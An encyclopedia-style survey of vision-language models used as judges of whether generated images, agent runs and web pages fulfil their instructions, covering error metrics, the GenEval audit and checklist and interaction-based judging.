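# Vision-language models as judges of whether an outcome matches the instruction, and how far they can be trusted

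## What a visual judge is asked and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Since about 2023, researchers have used VLMs to check the work of other systems. They show the model an instruction and a picture, screenshot or recording of the result, and ask whether the result fulfils the instruction. A model used this way is called a judge. Papers often call it a "verifier" instead when something else depends on its answer, such as the training of a second model.

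Using a vision-language model (VLM) as a judge is appealing because people often recognise a good outcome more easily than they can write a rule for one. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent (a program that operates a website for its user) with the task "add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart". A script can compare prices, but it has no obvious way to decide which cases are opaque. A person can usually tell from the product photos, and a VLM might be able to as well.

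### Instruction, evidence and verdict

Andrade and colleagues define a multimodal verifier as a function that takes a task and a trajectory and returns a number, optionally with extra output such as a written critique. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. It includes screenshots or video frames, actions and, where the system logs it, the agent's stated reasoning.

Judges differ in how much of the outcome they can see. A judge can see everything that matters in a generated picture, because the picture is the outcome. A screenshot of a shopping cart is only a view of the outcome, so whoever builds the judge has to decide how much of the record to include. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mostly gave its judge the final screenshot and the list of actions, because earlier screens had not helped in preliminary tests. In *MyPCBench*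 (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, the judge receives every screenshot of the run, up to 100 of them. *FailBench* (2026), which tests judges of robot tasks, provides the video clip if the model accepts video and 32 evenly spaced still frames if it does not.

The verdict also takes several forms. The simplest is yes or no. A judge can also give a score, say from 1 to 5, which the user may turn into a yes or no by setting a threshold. It can choose the better of two candidates or rank a whole batch. It can also grade against a rubric, which splits the instruction into separate criteria. *MyPCBench* has between 3 and 13 criteria per task, runs the judge once for each criterion, and adds up the weights of the criteria that pass. The weights for each task sum to one. A rubric for the phone case might give 0.2 for reaching the right product category, 0.3 for choosing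 an opaque case and 0.5 for choosing the cheapest such case. A run that ends with an opaque case that isn't the cheapest would score 0.5, whereas a yes-or-no judge should answer no.

Some designs ask about more than success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) also asks whether the agent took unnecessary actions with possible side effects and whether it got stuck in a loop. A success label alone may hide the fact that an agent bought two wrong cases along with the right one. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes "insufficient evidence" among the possible verdicts, so the judge isn't forced to answer yes or no.

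### Three ways to misjudge a phone case

Suppose the agent's run ends on a cart page that shows one black case at $6.99, and the judge accepts the run. The verdict could be wrong, or open to dispute, for three different reasons.

The instruction may be ambiguous. Two careful people could disagree about whether a smoky, tinted case counts as opaque, or whether "least expensive" includes delivery. A verdict that matches one person's answer will then be wrong by the other's standard.

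The evidence may leave out the decisive fact. The cart page shows what the agent chose and what it cost, but not whether the shop had a cheaper opaque case. The judge needs the search results to check that, or at least the list of actions. In a similar case, Pan and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to suspect failure if the user wants a shop's top-searched items and the agent never sorted by number of searches, even if the final page looks plausible.

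Finally, the judge may misread evidence that contains the answer. For example, the record may include the results page, with an opaque case at $4.99 in the second row, but the judge overlooks the case or draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Some errors call for a clearer instruction, some for a fuller record, and only misreadings call for a better judge. An error rate alone does not distinguish them. Pan and colleagues inspected 30 wrong verdicts from each of their judges on WebArena, a set of web tasks on self-hosted sites, and sorted them by cause. For a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4V, they attributed about 5% to misunderstood screenshots, 50% to faulty reasoning and 30% to ambiguous tasks or success criteria. In a variant where one model described the screen in words and another judged the description, the description had lost critical information in about 10% of errors. The samples are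 small, the percentages are rounded to the nearest 5%, and the models are now old, but a large share of the errors did not come from misreading the screen. They also found that about 10% of the correct verdicts rested on incorrect reasoning.

### Four uses, and the alternatives to a judge

People use verdicts in four ways. A benchmark counts them to score a system. A data pipeline uses them to keep only the attempts that pass, which then train another model. A running system uses them to choose among several attempts or to decide whether to try again. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the verdict can serve as the reward. The harm from a mistake depends on the use. Wrongly accepting a failed attempt inflates a benchmark score slightly, but in a training set it gives the model a failure to imitate.

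The older alternative is a programmatic checker, a hand-written script that tests the final state directly. For the phone case, it might look up the cart's contents in the shop's database and compare them with a stored product number. A correct script is hard to beat, but someone has to write one for every task, and it needs access to the environment. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that checkers cannot be applied to old recordings whose environment no longer exists. Physical tasks are harder still, because a simulator can report whether the block is in the box but a real kitchen provides no such signal. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) adds that no feedback mechanism can judge an outcome that nobody can observe.

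Checkers also make mistakes, mostly because their criteria are too narrow. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 web-agent trajectories from five benchmarks and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' own scripts. When a script passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, so they understated what the agents could do. On the same recordings, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that success rates from the scripts differed from human ones by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for a model judge built on GPT-4o. A script's pass was still stronger evidence of success than a model judge's, since experts agreed with at most 69.8% of the passes given by any of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested.

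Human raters can handle open-ended tasks, but they are slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human work labeling 1,019 computer-use trajectories, or about 47 minutes each, with three independent annotators per trajectory and a senior review of disagreements. That much work is reasonable for a test set but infeasible for the millions of verdicts that a training run may need, so human labels mostly serve to check the judge.

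### From success detectors to tests of the judges

The first work in this line came from robotics and reinforcement learning, where the lack of a reward signal had long been a bottleneck. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) had a model detect success by answering a question about a short clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Their model, a version of DeepMind's Flamingo, performed close to chance in a simulated household until they trained it further on human-labelled clips. It then reached 83–85% balanced accuracy (a measure defined below) on familiar tasks but only 59% on new ones. Later that year, in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that maps images and sentences into the same vector space,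 without extra training. They rewarded a simulated humanoid according to how closely its picture matched a sentence like "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of eight poses, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. CLIP gives only a similarity score, with no explanation, so it was a judge only in a limited sense. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) reported that larger models of this kind gave more accurate rewards, which raised hopes that scale would fix the errors.

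Tests of the judges themselves followed in 2024. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) credits the first step to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose *MLLM-as-a-Judge* compared model verdicts with human ones in three formats. When picking the better of two responses, GPT-4V agreed with people 77% of the time with ties excluded and 64% with ties allowed. Its scores on a 1-to-5 scale had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores, and some weaker models gave almost everything about a 4. Much of what these models judged was written answers to questions about images, so the results are little direct evidence of how well they can judge whether an agent completed an errand. Pan and colleagues studied that question for web and phone agents two months later, and *AgentRewardBench* followed in 2025 with expert labels.

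### Counting the errors

To test a judge one needs gold labels, the verdicts that the test treats as correct, usually from human annotators. Every common measure of a yes-or-no judge then comes from one table of four counts. Take 100 attempts, of which 80 succeeded and 20 failed:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Attempt failed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
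| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 88 of 100 (78 accepted successes plus 10 rejected failures), or 88%. *Success recall*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, here 78 of 80, or 97.5%. *Failure recall*, or specificity, is the share of true failures that it rejects, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two recalls, here about 74%; guessing at random would score 50%. *Youden's J* is success recall plus failure recall minus one, here 0.475. A J of zero means the verdict carries no information, because the judge accepts failures as readily as successes.

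*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The judge accepts 88% of attempts, and the gold labels mark 80% as successes. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, the two would agree on 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 72.8% of attempts. Actual agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.56.

An accuracy of 88% sounds respectable for a judge that misses half of all failures. The reason is that accuracy is also an average of the two recalls, but one weighted by how common each outcome is: 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 88%. When four attempts in five succeed, failure recall makes up only a fifth of the result. Compare this judge with a stricter one that accepts 70 of the 80 successes and 2 of the 20 failures, and with a rule that accepts everything:

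| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Success recall | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Failure recall | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 89% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.475 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first two have the same accuracy, and the useless rule scores only eight points lower. This matters because several studies of agent judges report over-acceptance, a tendency to pass failed attempts, more often than any other error.

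If the lenient judge evaluates a weaker agent, with 40 successes and 160 failures in 200 attempts, then at the same recalls it accepts 39 of the successes and 80 of the failures. Its accuracy drops to 59.5%, although the judge has not changed. Balanced accuracy and J stay the same. *FailBench* reports balanced accuracy because plain accuracy would reward a model for guessing the more common answer.

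When most attempts fail, accuracy overstates the quality of strict judges instead. Pan and colleagues reported 80.6% accuracy for their GPT-4V judge on WebArena, but the agent it evaluated succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a rule that always answered "failure" would have scored about 85%. The judge did provide information that such a rule lacks, but accuracy alone does not show how much.

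Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give another reason to prefer J, or balanced accuracy, which ranks judges identically. A judge with a low J makes different systems look alike. Suppose two agents truly succeed on 80% and 60% of tasks. The lenient judge reports 88% and 78.5%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 9.5. The ratio of the reported gap to the true one, 0.475, is exactly J. Given enough labelled examples, one can estimate this distortion and correct for it. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked systems best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly between zero and one, so many of the judges were far worse than any that would sensibly be used, and the size of the advantage may not carry over to realistic judges.

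They are also sceptical of kappa, because it measures the consistency of two raters and its correction for chance depends on how common each outcome is. The lenient judge's kappa falls from 0.56 to 0.27 when the weaker agent's attempts replace the original ones. Kappa is still a natural choice for comparing two human annotators, since neither's labels can be taken as the truth, but kappas from test sets with different success rates are not directly comparable.

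No single measure suits every use. Someone who filters training data needs to know precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. The lenient judge's precision is 89% on the original attempts (78 of 88) but 33% on the weaker agent's (39 of 119). Collot and colleagues count this dependence on the mix of successes and failures as a defect, and it is one when comparing judges. But it is useful for filtering, because it shows that two-thirds of the second training set would be failures. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure with this use in mind. Other errors can matter more when an agent retries rejected attempts. In a preliminary study, Pan and colleagues found that wrongly rejected successes hurt their agent more than wrongly accepted failures, because an agent forced to redo a finished task nearly always spoiled it. It is therefore safest to report both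 recalls and the share of true successes in the test set, because readers can calculate all the other measures from them.

All of this assumes that the gold labels are correct, but sometimes they are not. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator relabel one agent's WebArena runs, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. In the simulated household of Du and colleagues, human raters reached a balanced accuracy of only about 88% because they disagreed with one another. Scripts used as gold labels can also be wrong. Andrade and colleagues had to repair the checkers of VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, before they could use them. The checkers had faulty text matching, incorrect annotations and requirements that did not match the instructions. Once a judge's measured error is about as large as the disagreement among raters, a better score may only mean that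 the judge has learned the labelers' habits.

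## Judging generated images: the GenEval audit and question-by-question scoring

A generated image is the simplest thing for a judge to check, because the picture is the whole outcome. Researchers have also scored these images automatically for long enough to find out how well an old method works on images from newer generators.

The prompt "a green suitcase to the left of a dog" has four elements: a suitcase, its colour, a dog, and their relative position. Four methods for checking a picture against such a prompt have shaped the field, and they differ mainly in whether they check the elements separately or all at once.

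### Four ways to check one picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, did not use a model that answers in text. They started with an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it. Theirs had learned 80 kinds of object from MS COCO, a collection of real photographs. If the detector finds no suitcase or no dog with a confidence above 0.3, the image fails. To check position, a script compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colour, the script crops the image to the suitcase, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among sentences such as "a photo of a green suitcase" and "a photo of a red suitcase". An image passes only if it passes every check. (GenEval's own 553 prompts never combine colour with position, but the same parts could check both.)

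GenEval's results are easy to interpret because it reports why each failed image failed. On 1,200 images, it matched human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 88% of the time. A plain CLIP similarity score with a tuned threshold reached 80%, so GenEval's gain was small overall, though it was 22 points on counting prompts. Ghosh and colleagues already knew that objects with holes caused errors in the colour check and that the detector had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind.

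*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed checks with questions, which can cover materials, activities or weather as easily as colours. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each. The answer to one is "yes" if the image is faithful ("Is there a suitcase?"), and the answer to the other is the element itself ("What colour is the suitcase?"). A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the pipeline drops any question on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the prompt.

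On 800 images, TIFA scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIP similarity. Hu and colleagues also had people answer the same questions, to find out whether errors in the image or mistakes by the question-answering model caused answers to differ from the expected ones. With the best of the five models they tested, errors in the image caused most of the mismatches, and the model's mistakes caused less than 25%.

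In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) went back to asking a single question. Their method, VQAScore, inserts the whole prompt into "Does this figure show …? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the VLM assigns to "Yes".

They had two objections to splitting the prompt. First, the pieces may not make sense. One splitting method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" from "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", and the question no longer says which person it is about. Second, models lean towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered "yes" to 80% of the questions of this kind whose correct answer was "no", a failure recall of 20%. A model that says "yes" to two images may give "yes" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.6 for the other, so the probability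 can carry information that the answer alone does not.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions, and a method gets full credit only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. With the same underlying model, VQAScore earned full credit on 46% of items and TIFA on 16%, about what guessing would give. People earned full credit on 85.5%.

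Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combined the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per element, as TIFA does, but records the probability of the correct answer instead of the answer itself. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so none of the elements can go missing. Suppose the model gives 0.95 for the suitcase, 0.9 for the dog, 0.9 for the colour and 0.3 for the position. There are two ways to average these numbers:

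- Arithmetic mean: (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 ≈ 0.76
- Geometric mean: (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.69

The arithmetic mean estimates what share of the elements the image gets right, here about three in four. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate whether the image satisfies the whole prompt, because a single low score reduces it more than it reduces the arithmetic mean. If the position scored 0.01 instead of 0.3, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.69 and the geometric mean to 0.30.

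The geometric mean is useful for ranking images, but it shouldn't be read as the probability that everything is right. If the four probabilities were accurate and independent, that probability would be their product, about 0.23. Taking the fourth root raises it to 0.69. The same inflation appears in the published results. Human annotators judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied the whole prompt in 31.0% of cases, but its average geometric mean was 44.6%. The arithmetic mean, which estimates the share of elements that are correct, was much closer, at 82.8% compared with an actual share of 84.4%.

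### The audit of GenEval

GenEval became a standard test. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other generators used it as a main measure of how well their models follow prompts. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues checked whether its scores still agreed with people. They took eight generators released between 2022 and 2025 and produced an image for each of the 553 prompts. For six of the generators they did this a second time with longer, rewritten prompts. Three annotators judged every image, which gave 23,226 annotations. These are the results for the original prompts, in percent:

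| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, so a 17.7-point error can easily reverse a comparison. For example, GenEval scores Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people score it 5.4 points below.

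GenEval also errs toward rejecting good images, unlike many agent judges, which tend to accept failures. If people approve 93.1% of Gemini's images and GenEval passes only 75.4%, its success recall on those images is at most about 81%, even if it never passes a bad image.

A good part of the widening gap may come from better generators rather than from the detector getting worse on newer images. A judge whose success recall and failure recall are always 80% would report 45.5% for a generator that gets 42.5% of images right. That is only 3 points off, because the failures it wrongly passes make up for the successes it wrongly rejects. For a generator that gets 93.1% right, the same judge would report 75.9%, because there are few failures left to wrongly pass. Both reported scores are very close to the real ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini.

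But constant error rates can't explain everything in the table. Qwen-Image and Gemini have almost the same human score, yet GenEval underrates one by 11.0 points and the other by 17.7, so its recalls must differ between generators. Measuring a judge's error rates once may therefore not be enough to correct its scores for later generators.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the problem to the detector's training on COCO photographs, because newer generators produce images that look less like them. In one of Bagel's images, the detector labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird. Kamath and colleagues put this down to the settings in COCO's photographs, where a toothbrush is usually in a bathroom or someone's hand and birds are often in the sky. The script's position rule would probably also fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' boxes overlap so much.

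The audit also found that the test has become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people scored the top four generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, which leaves hardly any room to tell them apart. Researchers have kept using it. Three months after the audit, *RAISE* (2026), a method for refining images without further training, reported a GenEval score of 0.94 and said the benchmark correlates strongly with human judgment, which was a fair description of the 2023 results.

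### Do VLM judges drift too?

GenEval's judge is a detector plus CLIP, so the 17.7-point gap is not direct evidence about VLMs. Kamath and colleagues tested VLMs separately on a new benchmark, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts of 3 to 10 elements each. For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has 5. Annotators marked which elements each image got right, and an image counted as correct only if every element was right. The best generator got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts, so there are plenty of failures for a judge to detect.

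They measured agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC needs no threshold and, unlike the gap in the GenEval audit, doesn't change merely because a generator succeeds more often.

To look for drift, they ran VQAScore with three versions of the same VLM family: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). Each version had a high AUROC on generators older than itself and a progressively lower one on newer generators, so replacing the detector with a VLM did not eliminate drift. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to catch, but that alone would not explain why the decline starts at a different point for each version. The evidence is thin because the test covered only eight generators and three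 closely related judges.

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean declined less. Kamath and colleagues suspect that a narrow question, such as whether the suitcase is green, is less sensitive to an unfamiliar image style than a question about the whole scene. They haven't tested that explanation, and they warn that Soft-TIFA may drift too over a longer period.

With Qwen3-VL as the judge, and all generators pooled, the methods compare as follows:

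| Method | What it asks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA (geometric mean) | One question per element, keeping probabilities | 94.5% |
| VQAScore | One question about the whole prompt, keeping the probability | 92.4% |
| TIFA | Several questions, counting correct answers | 91.6% |

The differences are modest, but they are larger with an older judge. With Qwen2-VL, Soft-TIFA reached 93.0% and VQAScore 87.0%, so the older model with element-by-element questions did slightly better than the newer one with a single question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better, at 91.2% against 90.6% for Soft-TIFA.

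The test also suits Soft-TIFA unusually well, because its prompts come from templates that split cleanly into elements, and the annotators judged those same elements one by one. Winoground's captions are much harder to split, and the single question did much better on them. The choice between the two approaches should probably depend first on the prompts being judged. Separate questions suit a list of objects, colours and counts, but may not suit a sentence about who is doing what to whom.

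Splitting the prompt also can't help when the VLM misjudges an element. For verbs such as "chasing" or "jumping over", people marked 65.0% of elements correct, but Soft-TIFA's average score was 31.4%. A generator that had learned to draw these actions would get little credit for it.

Kamath and colleagues sensibly recommend open models as judges, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, making old scores impossible to reproduce. This doesn't prevent drift, however. Even a judge that never changes, and so always gives the same image the same score, can have different error rates as the images change. Detecting this requires new human labels for images from new generators.

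### Relevance, visual defects and exact details

*ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which questions a VLM can answer about an image. It covers new images and edits of existing ones, from 14 generators. Three people and a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the results on four criteria. For fairness, the researchers compared each rater, human or VLM, with the average of two human raters. The table shows rank correlations, and the last column shows how far the VLM's scores lay above or below the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

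| Criterion | Human with humans | VLM with humans | VLM's average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

On prompt relevance, the criterion closest to whether an image fulfils its instruction, the VLM agreed with people slightly better than another person did, and it was a little stricter. The exception was visual defects, where the VLM agreed with people less well than they agreed with each other and was too lenient. Sani and colleagues report that people consistently flagged unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts, which the VLM penalised too little. The average deviation of 0.06 is only about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale, but it could still matter for posters,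 charts and screenshots, where garbled text is often the main flaw.

These correlations pool good and bad generators, which makes judging easier. For images made from text alone, VLM and human scores correlated at 0.79 for Stable Diffusion XL but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the strongest generator in the study. The human raters also agreed less about GPT-Image-1's images. When nearly all the images are good, the remaining differences are small and partly a matter of taste, so judge error only partly explains the low correlation. Even so, the pooled correlation of 0.70 overstates how reliably the judge can compare two strong generators.

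Replacing scores with a checklist can make verdicts steadier. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for images that combine several reference pictures, for example one person's face with another's clothes. Gemini 3 Pro writes yes-or-no questions for each task and then answers them for each image. Four VLMs agreed with one another considerably more often on these checklists than on numerical scores.

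Judges can agree and still be wrong, so Zheng and colleagues also had five people answer 5,924 of the checklist questions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority answer 85.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Faulty questions caused few of the mismatches, since auditors found only 37 invalid questions among 2,962. A possible weakness is that every question counts "yes" as success, so a judge with the bias towards "yes" that Lin and colleagues observed would inflate every score. TIFA's second type of question gives some protection against this.

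Despite an error on roughly one question in seven, the ranking of generators was fairly stable. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the top three generators kept their places and the next three changed order. Errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but not for someone who needs a verdict on a single image.

Exact details are harder. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 prompts that demand things like 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, or a compass needle that points towards the setting sun. A VLM often gets such questions wrong when it answers straight away. They therefore make the judge produce evidence before there is any verdict:

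1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the relevant parts of the image. For the dice it draws a box around each one, and for the compass it extends the line of the needle and outlines the sun.
2. It checks whether each mark is in the right place, and tries again if not.
3. An ordinary program works out the answer from the marks. It counts the boxes and adds up the numbers, or tests whether the line meets the sun.

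On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, direct answers agreed with people 68.4% of the time, while answers based on marked evidence agreed 91.5% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The improvement makes sense because the VLM no longer has to locate, count and add all at once, and a program can do the arithmetic without error.

Across all 365 questions in the human study, including easy ones, the system accepted 174 of the 187 cases that people passed (a success recall of 93.0%) and rejected 174 of the 178 that they failed (a failure recall of 97.8%). Of its 17 errors, 13 were wrong rejections. However, the human answers and the judge's answers went through the same scoring programs, which were written by another AI model, Claude Opus 5. If a program tests the wrong thing, both sets of answers will produce the same wrong result.

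The system also withholds a task, instead of guessing, when the judge can't place its marks after several attempts. Withholding a task is better than giving an unreliable verdict, but it happens more often with weak generators (the rate of withheld tasks had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the generators' scores). Each generator's score therefore covers a somewhat different set of prompts. If many of the withheld images are failures, weak generators look better than they should.

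Finally, the procedure takes a lot of compute, because the VLM has to read an image 59.5 times on average to score it. That is manageable for a benchmark, but harder to manage when the verdicts serve as rewards for training an image generator, a use that Hu and colleagues had already proposed for TIFA in 2023.

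## Judging rendered web pages and interactive programs

Unlike a generated picture, a generated web page is a program, so it can look right and still fail when someone uses it. Suppose the instruction is to build a shop page where customers can filter phone cases by price. A screenshot can show a price slider above a grid of cases, but not whether moving the slider removes the expensive ones. Reading the code isn't enough either, because code for a filter may be present and still not work. Most judges of web pages therefore run the code in a browser, take screenshots, and give a VLM both the screenshots and the code.

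### From code to a score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtifactsBench*, applied this method to 1,825 tasks, including web applications, games, simulations and vector graphics. Each response goes through three steps:

1. A script extracts the code from the model's answer and runs it in a browser window of 1024 × 768 pixels.
2. The script takes three screenshots, before, during and after a scripted interaction.
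3. A VLM receives the task, the full answer with its code, the screenshots and a ten-item checklist, and gives each item up to 10 points.

A language model drafts the checklist for each task, and people revise it. The model is told to adapt four items to the task and keep the other six close to a standard set, which covers robustness, innovative features, redundancy, code quality, visual design and smooth interaction. The score therefore measures general quality as well as whether the page does what the user asked. A plain shop page with a working filter would lose points for lacking innovative features. One standard item requires a response within 100 milliseconds of a click, which three still pictures can't show, so the judge has to guess from the code whether the page meets it.

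The code and the screenshots seem to complement each other. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two responses was better, it agreed with human experts 79.1% of the time from the code alone, 74.9% from the screenshots alone, and 91.0% from both. With one screenshot instead of three, agreement was 87.1%. It is less clear whether screenshots helped the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its agreement was 71.3% with three screenshots, but *ArtifactsBench* gives two different figures for it without screenshots, 72.4% and 61.8%.

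### What screenshots leave out

Three screenshots still show only a few of a page's possible states. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding models, lists form validation, movement between pages, and menus that open only after a click as examples of what screenshots can miss. Screenshots taken at a single window size also don't show whether the page adapts to a phone.

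Human labels can have the same gap. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains models to build web pages, had professional annotators compare screenshots of finished pages to check an automated judge. Their comments showed that disagreements concentrated on interactions, such as whether a filter narrows the list correctly. The human labels were a poor standard for those requirements because the annotators had seen only screenshots, while the judge had operated the pages.

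Judges that operate the page differ in how often they look at the result. In the Qwen Team's design, a model lists the clicks and keystrokes in advance, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording. This takes little compute, but the plan can't adapt if the page behaves unexpectedly. In *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, the judge is an agent that works through a checklist. For each item, it reads the code, clicks, types and looks again before deciding. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites through conversation, gives its agent tools to crop part of the page and compare its appearance before and after an action, which helps with details like a subtle hover effect.

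An agent can also fail to operate a page that works. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, measured this with 502 small tasks on generated pages, such as opening a "Market" tab. Human annotators found that 279 of the tasks were possible and 223 were not. An agent called UI-TARS-1.5 tried to carry out each task, while GPT-4.1 only read the code. The failure recalls below follow from the published precision and recall:

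| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent operating the page | 70% | 81% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 90% | 56% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent have the same accuracy but make nearly opposite errors. GPT-4.1 passed 44% of the impossible tasks, often because the relevant code was present but did not work. The agent rejected 30% of the possible tasks, in one case because it overlooked a "regenerate" button.

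Newer agents make fewer false rejections. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, tested models from the GPT-5.6 family on 412 requirements for generated games, most of them drawn from users' complaints and then checked by a person. With the strongest model, playing the game instead of only reading its code raised failure recall from 63.0% to 71.1%, while success recall barely changed, from 91.0% to 92.1%. Unlike earlier agents, it caught more failures without rejecting more working requirements, but it still missed 29% of the broken ones.

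Interaction helped less with predicting which of two websites a user would prefer. On 6,858 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with users 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% after an agent explored both sites. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, Chi and colleagues found no significant gain from the screenshot or the exploration. They suspect this model makes poor use of visual information.

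### Rankings and single verdicts

*ArtifactsBench* reports strong agreement between its judge and people. *WebDevJudge* concludes that current judges can't effectively replace human evaluation, because the best judge matched the human labels on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people.

Part of the contrast comes from what each figure measures. The main figure in *ArtifactsBench*, 94.4%, measures how closely a ranking of models based on the judge's scores matches the ranking from WebDev Arena, a public site where users vote between pages built by two anonymous models. It depends on how many places each model moves between the two rankings, and identical rankings score 100%. If 0% means the largest possible disagreement, as is usual, a random order would score about 33%.

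A ranking can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose model A builds the better page on 60% of tasks, and a judge picks the better page 70% of the time, whichever model built it. The judge will pick A's page on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks. Over 1,825 tasks, that is more than three standard errors above an even split, so A will almost certainly rank first. This holds only if the judge's errors favour neither model. If the judge tends to pick pages with longer code and B writes longer code, adding tasks won't remove the bias.

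The Qwen Team measured both kinds of agreement on 671 web tasks and eight models. One judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking, but the judge agreed with people on only 34.2% of 15,698 individual "battles". Agreement that far below half probably means ties counted as a third possible answer. The other judge did worse on the ranking (0.810) but better on the battles (40.4%), so which judge looks better can depend on the measure.

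Rankings of a few models are weak evidence. *SchemaGUI* (2026), a benchmark for generated interfaces, supports its automatic scores with a rank correlation of 0.90 across five models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five gives that correlation, and a random order would do at least as well about 4% of the time.
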